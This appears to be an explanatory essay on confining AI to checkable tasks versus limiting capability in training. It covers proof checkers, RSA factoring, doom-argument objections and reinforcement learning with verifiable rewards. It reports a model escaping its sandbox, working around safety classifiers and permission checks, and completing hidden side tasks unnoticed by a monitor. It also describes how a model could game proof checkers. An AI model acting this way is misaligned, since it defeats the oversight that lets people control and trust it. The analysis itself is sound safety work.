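# Restricting AI to checkable tasks or limiting what training makes it able to do

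## Limits on use and limits on capability

A developer can limit a powerful AI model by restricting what people use the finished model for, or by training it so that it never gains certain abilities. One proposal for restricting use is to give AI only work whose results someone can check, such as formal proofs and tested code. Critics object that a rule about use does not change what the model is able to do, and that training a model to be good at proofs and code may well make it good at much else.

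Two products from the American company Anthropic illustrate a restriction on use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has relaxed safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the technical documentation and reported no other difference between them.

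For a customer who wants help with hacking, the difference is large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released in September with the preceding pair of models, gives figures for that pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 a collection of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to do something the browser should forbid. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, though against a stripped-down test version without Firefox's outer defences. Fable 5.1 has identical weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does), so the underlying model is no worse at hacking. But its safeguards detect hacking requests and hand them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

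### From training text to output

A capability limit is a choice made in training so that the finished model lacks an ability or stays below some general level. The earliest place to apply one is in the training text, which developers collect largely from the internet, strip of duplicates and clean up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers can also filter this data to remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

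The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples, and each error slightly changes its weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting unseen text. A developer who wanted a generally weaker model could stop while the loss was still high, or train a smaller model on less data. That would be a much blunter capability limit than data filtering, since it would make the model worse at both chemistry and poetry.

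Post-training then turns the raw predictor into something useful. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When the tasks are mathematics or code, an automatic check can score the outputs, and researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A developer can therefore also limit capability during post-training, by leaving out some kinds of tasks.

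Models also learn to refuse requests during post-training, but a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen still has the ability to explain it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, covers tests on a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the finished model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, also distinguishes refusal training from "capability suppression", the actual removal of an ability. Shah and colleagues would like to be able to remove abilities, but they consider this technically elusive so far and worry that it may impair too many good uses.

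Once training has produced a model's weights, the only limits available without further training are deployment restrictions, the rules or technical barriers that govern what people may use the model for, who may use it, and which tools it gets.

A model's weights do nothing by themselves, so developers build software around them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system around it, with a chat window, web access and content processing. This software may include tools such as a browser or an email account, permissions that determine which tools the model may use without asking, and "scaffolding", which helps the model plan and pursue a goal over many steps. Developers can restrict any of these parts. For example, they can withhold the email account, or grant it and require a person to approve every message.

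Anthropic's safeguards act on the conversation. In Fable 5.1, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and escalates anything that looks like cybersecurity to a separate trained model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request to Fable 5 was blocked in the app, an Opus model answered instead and a notice informed the user. Programmers who connected their own software got a refusal with a reason, unless they had opted into the same fallback. These safeguards also catch harmless requests, though at the June launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

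These protections work only while people reach the model through the developer's system. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the unsafeguarded biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think that such states were making this a priority. A thief who took the weights would get the model's abilities without the filters, which would remain on Anthropic's servers. If the model lacked an ability, the stolen copy would lack it too, at least until somebody trained it further.

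The choice of limit also determines what a developer has to prove. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a model is safe from misuse. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of dangerous tasks, citing tests in which it fails at them. Or it can concede that the model is dangerous and show that testers who attacked the safeguards did not get far enough to matter. Evidence from such attacks is harder to interpret. It measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards, and they acknowledge that turning this into an estimate of overall risk needs more research.

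### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A model's capability is what it can do when somebody prompts it, equips it or trains it further with reasonable effort, whether or not anyone allows it to. By that definition, Fable has every hacking ability that Mythos has. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. Opportunity is what its surroundings make possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, calls capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors. Its "extrinsic" factors, grouped here as opportunity, are the deployment context (the job and the environment in which the system does it), affordances (its means of affecting the world) and permissions (its authorisation to use them).

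Harm requires capability, propensity and opportunity at once. For a hospital's appointment-scheduling model to wipe the patient records, it must have the skills to get into the database and delete them. It must also use those skills, whether because of a person's instruction, a goal of its own or a mistake. Finally, it must be connected to the database. Removing any one of these conditions would protect the records. A list of dangerous abilities is therefore not enough to show how likely harm is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that to judge this likelihood, evaluators must also assess a system's tendency to use the dangerous abilities it has.

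A model can have the capability to do something without the propensity to do it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to complete a hidden side task while another model watched for it, and in one setting it succeeded unnoticed 22% of the time. When the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. That is somewhat reassuring, but the test result weakens this evidence somewhat, because the better a model is at evading monitors, the less a clean monitoring record shows about its behavior.

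A model doesn't need harmful propensities to be dangerous, because a person who wants to cause harm only needs it to obey. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) separates the AI system from its operator and context, and observes that some operators want to cause harm. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who has the bad intent. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, and in mistakes it is nobody. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. One of their remedies for mistakes is to improve the system's capabilities, which suggests that a capability limit may remove a dangerous skill but make mistakes more likely.

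A deployment restriction changes the opportunities open to the model or the user, while a capability limit changes what the model can do. Refusal training, and alignment more generally, target propensity instead. Stix and colleagues concentrate on opportunity because nobody yet understands well how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control, whereas an organisation can already decide which tools and permissions to grant.

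The three are not independent, because a capable enough model can make opportunities for itself. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. It also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task. These incidents were minor, but they show that the strength of a restriction depends partly on the capability of the model it restricts. Stix and colleagues worry that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more tools and permissions.

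Opportunity can also make up for modest ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, points out that a narrow capability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may together allow effective action in a suitable workflow. A mediocre model that controls a power station is more worrying than a brilliant one that can only print theorems, provided that restriction actually holds.

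### Checkable work

A task is checkable if somebody can test whether its result is correct without trusting the system that produced it. The clearest example is a formal proof, which is written in a language strict enough for a computer program to check every step. Anthropic reports that, before their release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A mathematician who suspected the models of incompetence or bad intent could still run the checker and rely on the answer.

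Advice on national policy is hard to check. If a government asks an AI whether to raise the retirement age, the effects of the decision will take decades to appear, nobody will see what the other choice would have led to, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. A minister must either trust the adviser or redo much of the thinking. A misaligned system could therefore do what Shah and colleagues fear and give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. Anthropic lists undermining decisions within major governments among the ways a model of this kind could cause harm once it is on general release. Restricting AI to proofs and tested code would prevent this to the extent that people obeyed the rule.

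However, a checkable task can still be harmful. The Firefox exploits were checkable because each one either copied a secret file to another directory or failed to. A rule that allowed all checkable tasks and no others would therefore allow some of the requests that Fable's safeguards are meant to block. A cautious developer would probably want both this rule and Anthropic's, which forbids only certain subjects.

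Views differ on how much confining a broadly capable model to checkable work reduces danger. One view is that restrictions on use remove most of the danger, because a model cannot do harm through a channel it does not have. A harsher view is that only capability limits count, since some model, user or thief will eventually be able to get past any restriction on use. The two kinds of limit may also each cover dangers the other misses, which seems closest to the layered defences that Shah and colleagues recommend.

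## How a restriction to checkable tasks works

Under a restriction to checkable tasks, people state a problem precisely, the model proposes an answer, and a checker that does not rely on the model accepts or rejects it. People use only the accepted answers and ignore everything else the model produces, including its opinions about the problem.

The most famous result of a process like this is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of one function, which govern how the prime numbers thin out, all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. That was too long for any referee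 to read, but a day later the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives their reasons.

Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's or Claude's version. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the new library matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the library themselves. Volunteers also exported the bare proof as inert data so that no hidden code could interfere, and several checking programs, some written by outside programmers, then accepted it.

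*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks in more detail. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and one outside checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This reliance on related models would be a worry if nobody else had done the same checks.

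### Stating the problem

The checker cannot verify that people asked for the right thing. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

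Asking for a proof of a false statement is harmless, since nobody can prove it. It is worse to set a requirement that is too easy to meet. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker will not detect the omission.

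Real statements can be much longer than this. Axiom, an AI company, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, understanding what the code proves means reading around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the key groups. Readers can also be wrong about which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said it did, but a hurried reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed so.

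### Proofs, tests and experts

Proof checkers are the strongest kind of checker. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. Mistakes in the rest of Lean, which helps people and models write proofs, can't make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel works correctly.

Until recently this was too laborious for most purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days. So a rule that confines AI to formal proofs now leaves it far more to do than it would have two years ago.

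A test suite is a weaker check because it compares a program's results with the right ones only on chosen inputs, which reveals little about the others. A function that takes a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests would cover almost none of them. Tests still tend to catch ordinary mistakes, because those usually affect many inputs, but they are more likely to miss mistakes that affect only rare cases.

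In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) describe using Claude Opus 5.5 to check CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The model rewrote CPython's functions line by line in Lean, tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about the copies. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 let an ordinary Python program crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory, even though CPython has been widely used for decades. The proofs apply only to the Lean copies, so the tests are the only evidence that a copy behaves like the original.

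Expert review comes last, at least for long and technical work. After about four years, the referees of Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, which is partly why Hales went on to formalise it. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. Unlike a kernel, an expert can notice when a correct theorem is not the one anybody wanted, but can also be persuaded by a well-written argument. If the concern is that a model may be trying to mislead people, expert review only partly counts as checking, because the expert may end up trusting the model.

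### How often wrong answers pass

Let e be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer. The probability that it rejects one wrong answer is then 1 − e, and the probability that it rejects k of them in a row is (1 − e)^k, if the attempts are independent. So the probability that at least one wrong answer gets through is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If e = 0.001, the chance that a checker passes at least one wrong answer is about 9.5% over 100 wrong answers and about 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 wrong answers, e would have to be about one in 100,000. A busy model could easily make 1,000 attempts in a day.

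Measuring e is also hard. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, distinguish false alarms, in which a checker flags something correct, from missed alarms, in which it fails to flag an error. Engineers can find false alarms by reviewing what the checker flags. Missed alarms leave nothing to review, so Regehr and Livinskii had to create wrong answers by making small random changes to programs, then see whether the tool flagged them.

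Even a good estimate of e from random errors would be too low for a model that looks for the checker's flaws. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts an answer only if 20 yes-or-no details of it all take particular values. A random wrong answer passes about once in a million attempts, so by the formula 21 random attempts would have a 0.002% chance of success. But if each rejection reveals whether one of the details was right, a model that remembers its rejections can work through the details one at a time and pass within 21 attempts. If it can read the checker's source code, it might find the flaw without any failed attempts. Once it has found a wrong answer that passes, the same trick will usually keep working.

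Using two checkers helps less than one might hope, for the same reason. If each accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, both accept the same wrong answer only once in a million times provided their errors are independent, but a proof can be constructed in a way that triggers errors in both. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, nanoda, accepted it even though it was false. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and that part contained an expression that nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted.

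The damage was small. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after they received a report of the kernel bug, and the newest version of nanoda no longer had the other bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, noted that other proof assistants have had such bugs too. He doubted that independent checkers were worth much, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later de Moura reported some evidence that independent checkers do help. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

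Since then Lean has gained better checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under heavy supervision from the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. The assurance is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but it rules out a large class of programming mistakes. A second version, written in another programming language, protects against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The Riemann proof passed both versions.

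The risk also depends on whether models try to fool proof checkers. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that strong AI models became very good at finding bugs in them in 2026, but that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one in Lean without being asked. For formal proofs, a false theorem therefore now looks very unlikely to get through, and a bad theorem statement is probably the greater risk. Test suites and expert reviewers offer no such guarantee, and a model that searched for their weaknesses would find them much more easily.

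### The case for the restriction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that only answers questions an oracle. He argues that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful if people ask it for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as proofs. A proof that passes the check is as good from a hostile oracle as from a friendly one.

An advantage of restricting AI to checkable tasks is that nobody has to find out whether the model is honest or what it is trying to do. Most other safety methods require this, and current ways of doing it are unreliable.

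Bostrom also suggests checking a random sample of answers when checking all of them would take too much work. If a tenth of an oracle's answers are wrong and people check 50 of them, they have a better than 99% chance of finding an error. But this fails for questions that people could never check. A deceptive oracle might answer honestly only when it could be caught, so every answer in the sample could be correct while the answers nobody can check are lies.

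K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, including developing new services, instead of as one agent with its own goals. A translation service might know an enormous amount about the world, because that helps it translate, and still do nothing but translate. If this is right, a developer can safely limit a model without keeping it ignorant. Drexler says that the approach mitigates the problem of controlling general AI agents but does not solve it, and that the same services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

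A third proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would extend proof beyond mathematics by giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It relies on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how current flows, and the specification might forbid loading any line beyond its limit. An operator could then accept only plans that came with a valid proof.

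If this worked, it would remove the restriction's biggest drawback, which is that proofs and code are only a small part of what people want from AI. The difficulty is again in the statement being proved. In Shah and colleagues' example, the world model leaves out the maintenance that a power line needs, so the line burns out even though the proof is valid. Engineers already model power grids in detail, but it is much harder to imagine a reliable mathematical model of a country's politics.

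### Correct answers that do harm

A perfect checker ensures only that an answer is correct, and a correct answer can still do harm. Factoring the number 3233 can illustrate this. Finding its prime factors by hand means trying 2, 3, 5 and so on, until the sixteenth prime, 53, divides it evenly to give 61. Checking takes one multiplication, 53 × 61 = 3233.

The encryption method RSA relies on this difference in difficulty. Suppose Alice publishes the numbers 3233 and 17. To send her the message 65, Bob raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, which is 2790. To read it, Alice does the same with 2790 and a secret exponent, 2753, and gets 65 back. She calculated the secret exponent from the factors of 3233, which are 53 and 61. She multiplied (53 − 1) by (61 − 1) to get 3120, then found 2753 as a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided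 by 3120. The factors of 3233 are easy to check, but anyone else who finds them can also calculate the secret exponent and read all her messages.

Real keys are much larger, but the records are rising. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits (862 bits), as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Weis (2026) prints the number and its two factors in *RSA-896*, and anyone with a computer can multiply the factors to check the result. In both cases, AI coding agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics chips, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

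These were challenge numbers, so no one lost any secrets. Ordinary computers still can't factor 2048-bit keys, the usual minimum today. Older 1024-bit keys are more vulnerable. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures with them.

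The other example from November concerns the encryption that should eventually replace RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so governments and companies are moving to methods that rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two lattice standards. Reviewers said current data remains safe. Chowdhary (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI nonetheless joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

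The news site The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the findings filled four papers, with proofs that a computer had checked in Lean. The findings would therefore have passed the strictest version of the restriction. Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and one described the attack.

A developer could ban dangerous subjects, as Anthropic does for hacking, but the ban could miss requests to factor a 309-digit number or prove a lemma about lattices, because these are number theory problems and don't mention hacking. Banning all of number theory would also have prevented the three papers that support the new encryption. Publication probably did more good than harm in these cases, since it warned people to replace weak keys before criminals could break them, but a criminal with the same model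 would not have published the results.

### Red cars and blue cars

Some critics think that the proposal has a deeper problem than the occasional harmful theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. The book's website answers common objections, and one of its pages is If Anyone Builds It's *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*

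The page's first example is an AI whose only task is to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It would just talk, and would need no robots or laboratories. But to persuade people who are wary of it, it would have to predict their reactions in detail and steer them towards an unlikely outcome. An AI that could do that would have very general reasoning skills. Developers cannot make those skills work only on politicians, because they train AI systems instead of designing them part by part. The page compares this to training an AI to drive red cars. The AI would predictably be able to drive blue cars too, so it would be foolish to base a safety plan on its being unable to.

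This argument about capability is convincing for persuasion, which draws on so much knowledge of people and the world, but it is less obviously right for proofs. A superhuman chess program cannot drive a car, so some skills do stay narrow, and it would take experiments to find out how far skill at mathematics spreads. Even if an AI is able to do other tasks, its operators may still be able to restrict it to checkable ones. The page's answer is that a sufficiently capable AI would notice that its goals were better served outside its operators' control. This also assumes that the AI has goals its operators did not intend and that it could find a way to escape their control.

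### Narrow or useful

If Anyone Builds It raises a different objection to a system that only produces proofs, though such a system looks more likely to be safe. It argues that nobody knows of a statement an AI could prove that would stop the next AI from getting hold of a biological laboratory and ruining the future. "I am safe to use" won't work because it is an English sentence, not a mathematical one. If people knew how to express it precisely, the argument goes, they would understand intelligence so well that they could probably just design a safe AI.

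The page accuses supporters of a "shell game". When they discuss danger, they imagine a system that can only print proofs of particular statements, but when they discuss benefits, they imagine some unspecified theorem with an enormous effect on the world. The page argues that a system narrow enough to fit the first description will not matter much. It compares Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and changed little in the economy, with ChatGPT, which could do many things and made people expect large changes.

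Yudkowsky had discussed an even tighter restriction earlier. *Relevant limited AI*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, describes a "Provability Oracle" in a shielded box that receives a theorem and writes a formal proof. A sandboxed verifier, whose exact code the oracle does not know, checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and discards it. People learn only that a theorem is provable, so the oracle cannot hide a message to them in the text of the proof.

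They concede that a system like this might be containable, but object that nobody had come up with a plan to save the world using a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. Saying that humanity should build only Provability Oracles would not be enough, because humanity lacks the coordination to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely, and the oracle would do nothing to stop others from building something else. They leave open the problem of finding a task that a safely limited AI could do and that would make a large difference.

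### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

AI has now produced the Riemann proof, which mathematicians had wanted since 1859. This makes it harder to argue from Deep Blue that narrow outputs have little value, so that part of the objection looks dated. The proof is an enormous benefit to science, and people could check it in a day without trusting Claude.

But *If Anyone Builds It* makes a claim about preventing catastrophe, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not make it any harder for a company to train a dangerous model. The same goes for proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

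Some of the year's other checkable work is more relevant. Con-leche makes it harder for a model to get a false proof accepted, the CPython project found bugs that attackers might have used, and three of the lattice papers supported encryption that people will depend on. Work like this could make the world somewhat harder for a hostile AI or a human criminal to attack, which is worthwhile even though no single theorem saves the world. But Yudkowsky and alexei asked for something that would prevent somebody else from building a more dangerous system, and none of this work does, so their problem remains open.

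The results also support the other half of the dilemma, because the models behind them were not narrow. Claude, which helped find the Riemann proof, also writes software and chats with the public. A model trained only in mathematics could conceivably have done the same, and researchers have tried to train narrow models, but the mathematics of 2026 came largely from general ones. Claude's part in the proof is therefore evidence that restricted outputs can be very valuable, but not that a system able to produce them would be safe without the restriction.

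The provability oracle would also have deprived mathematicians of most of what they gained. It would have output a single 1 instead of Alpöge's 17 million lines, so mathematicians would know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but wouldn't have the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, which requires people to read at least some of what the model wrote.

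The objection sets a high standard. Someone might support the restriction only because a powerful model confined to proofs is less dangerous than the same model with an email account and a laboratory, which could be true even if the proofs never prevent a catastrophe. The dilemma is a much stronger argument against a company that says it must build ever more powerful models because their checkable work will make everyone safe. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a worldwide ban on AI that does anything except output proofs could perhaps work, but says that all the safety would then come from the ban. This may slightly understate the AI's contribution, because governments would probably accept such a ban more easily if it still let them have proofs like Alpöge's.

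## How reinforcement learning on mathematics and code builds general skill

A checker can be used to train a model as well as to decide which of its answers people may use. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works on problems with checkable answers, and the check determines which of its behaviours become more common. The training rewards whatever the model did on the way to a right answer. Much of that has little to do with mathematics or code, so the training can also make the model better at other kinds of task.

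### One training step

One problem in the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. In a training step, a model attempts a problem like this several times. Its attempts differ because it chooses each token, a short piece of text, partly at random. An automatic check scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

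A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the attempts with each other. It calculates an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean, is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

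The training program then changes the model's weights slightly to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The advantage sets the size of the push, so in this example a correct attempt counts three times as much as a wrong one. Developers usually limit how much one step can push a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%. In some of their training runs for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used batches of 1,024 attempts, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems.

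Training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rare. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of only +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the training works only on problems the model already solves some of the time.

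This training is crude because it gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, even if the attempt included a pointless detour or two mistakes that cancelled out. But useful steps are more common in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and pointless detours aren't, so over thousands of problems the model gradually learns to take useful steps more often.

### Habits that earn the reward

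*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of reinforcement learning with an AIME problem that asks how many pairs (x, y) satisfy an equation. The equation can be rewritten as (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0, so a pair is a solution if either bracket equals zero. The first bracket gives 51 pairs and the second gives 67, but both include x = 0, y = 0, so the right answer is 117, not 118. A pretrained model missed the overlap, while a version of it trained with reinforcement learning checked for it and got the answer right.

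The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems raised its single-attempt success rate from 10% to 19.3%. Its answers became about twice as long, and it wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

To find out which changes mattered, Zhang and colleagues let the pretrained version of the model write the answer, but used the trained version's choice wherever the two chose different next tokens. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just forcing the pretrained version to start with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35%. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the rest, which suggests that the trained version had learned when to stop and check, not just to do it more often.

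Checking for overlap is useful far outside mathematics. A company that adds up the customers on two mailing lists will count anyone on both lists twice unless it checks. Splitting a problem into parts, testing a step before relying on it, and going back when an approach fails are also widely useful, and a mechanic looking for an electrical fault does all three. Using tools and persisting after a failure help with almost any long task. The GRPO formula doesn't refer to mathematics, so training with it strengthens these habits whenever they lead to right answers. A model could still learn to use them only when it sees an equation, so researchers need experiments to find out how far they carry over.

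Skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over fairly well within a single kind of problem. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 25 + 3 × 7 = 46. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with unfamiliar structures. This suggests they had learned sub-steps they could recombine. They remained weak at some long, lopsided chains of steps.

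*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine several skills also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. The paper compares this to AI agents, which may know how to search a database and update a calendar but still have to learn to use the result of one step to choose the next.

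### Why coding is practice at using a computer

In training, a model might have to fix an online shop's software so that customers can't use a discount code twice. It gets a terminal, where it can type commands to the computer. It searches hundreds of files for the relevant code, runs the software to reproduce the fault, installs a missing package, edits two files and runs the tests. One fails, so it reads the error message and tries something else. The reward depends only on the final tests, but it strengthens everything the model did to pass them.

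Most of the work in a long coding task is ordinary computer work. The commands that find, copy and edit files in a shop's code do the same in a hospital's records system. A long coding task therefore also trains agentic skill, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by planning, using tools and correcting errors. Formal proofs can provide some of the same practice if the model runs the proof checker itself and corrects the errors it reports. The agents that helped set the RSA records in September needed a lot of this skill as well as number theory.

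Long tasks also reward reliability. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. A model that still makes mistakes on 5% of steps can reach 99% by noticing and fixing four out of five of them. Tests that score only the finished program therefore strongly reward learning to recover from errors, a skill that would be just as useful to an agent breaking into a network.

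A developer who trains a model only on checkable tasks may still end up with a capable general agent. The rule "train only on what can be checked" allows both short mathematics problems without tools and long programming projects, though the mathematics problems would give the model much less practice at using a computer.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

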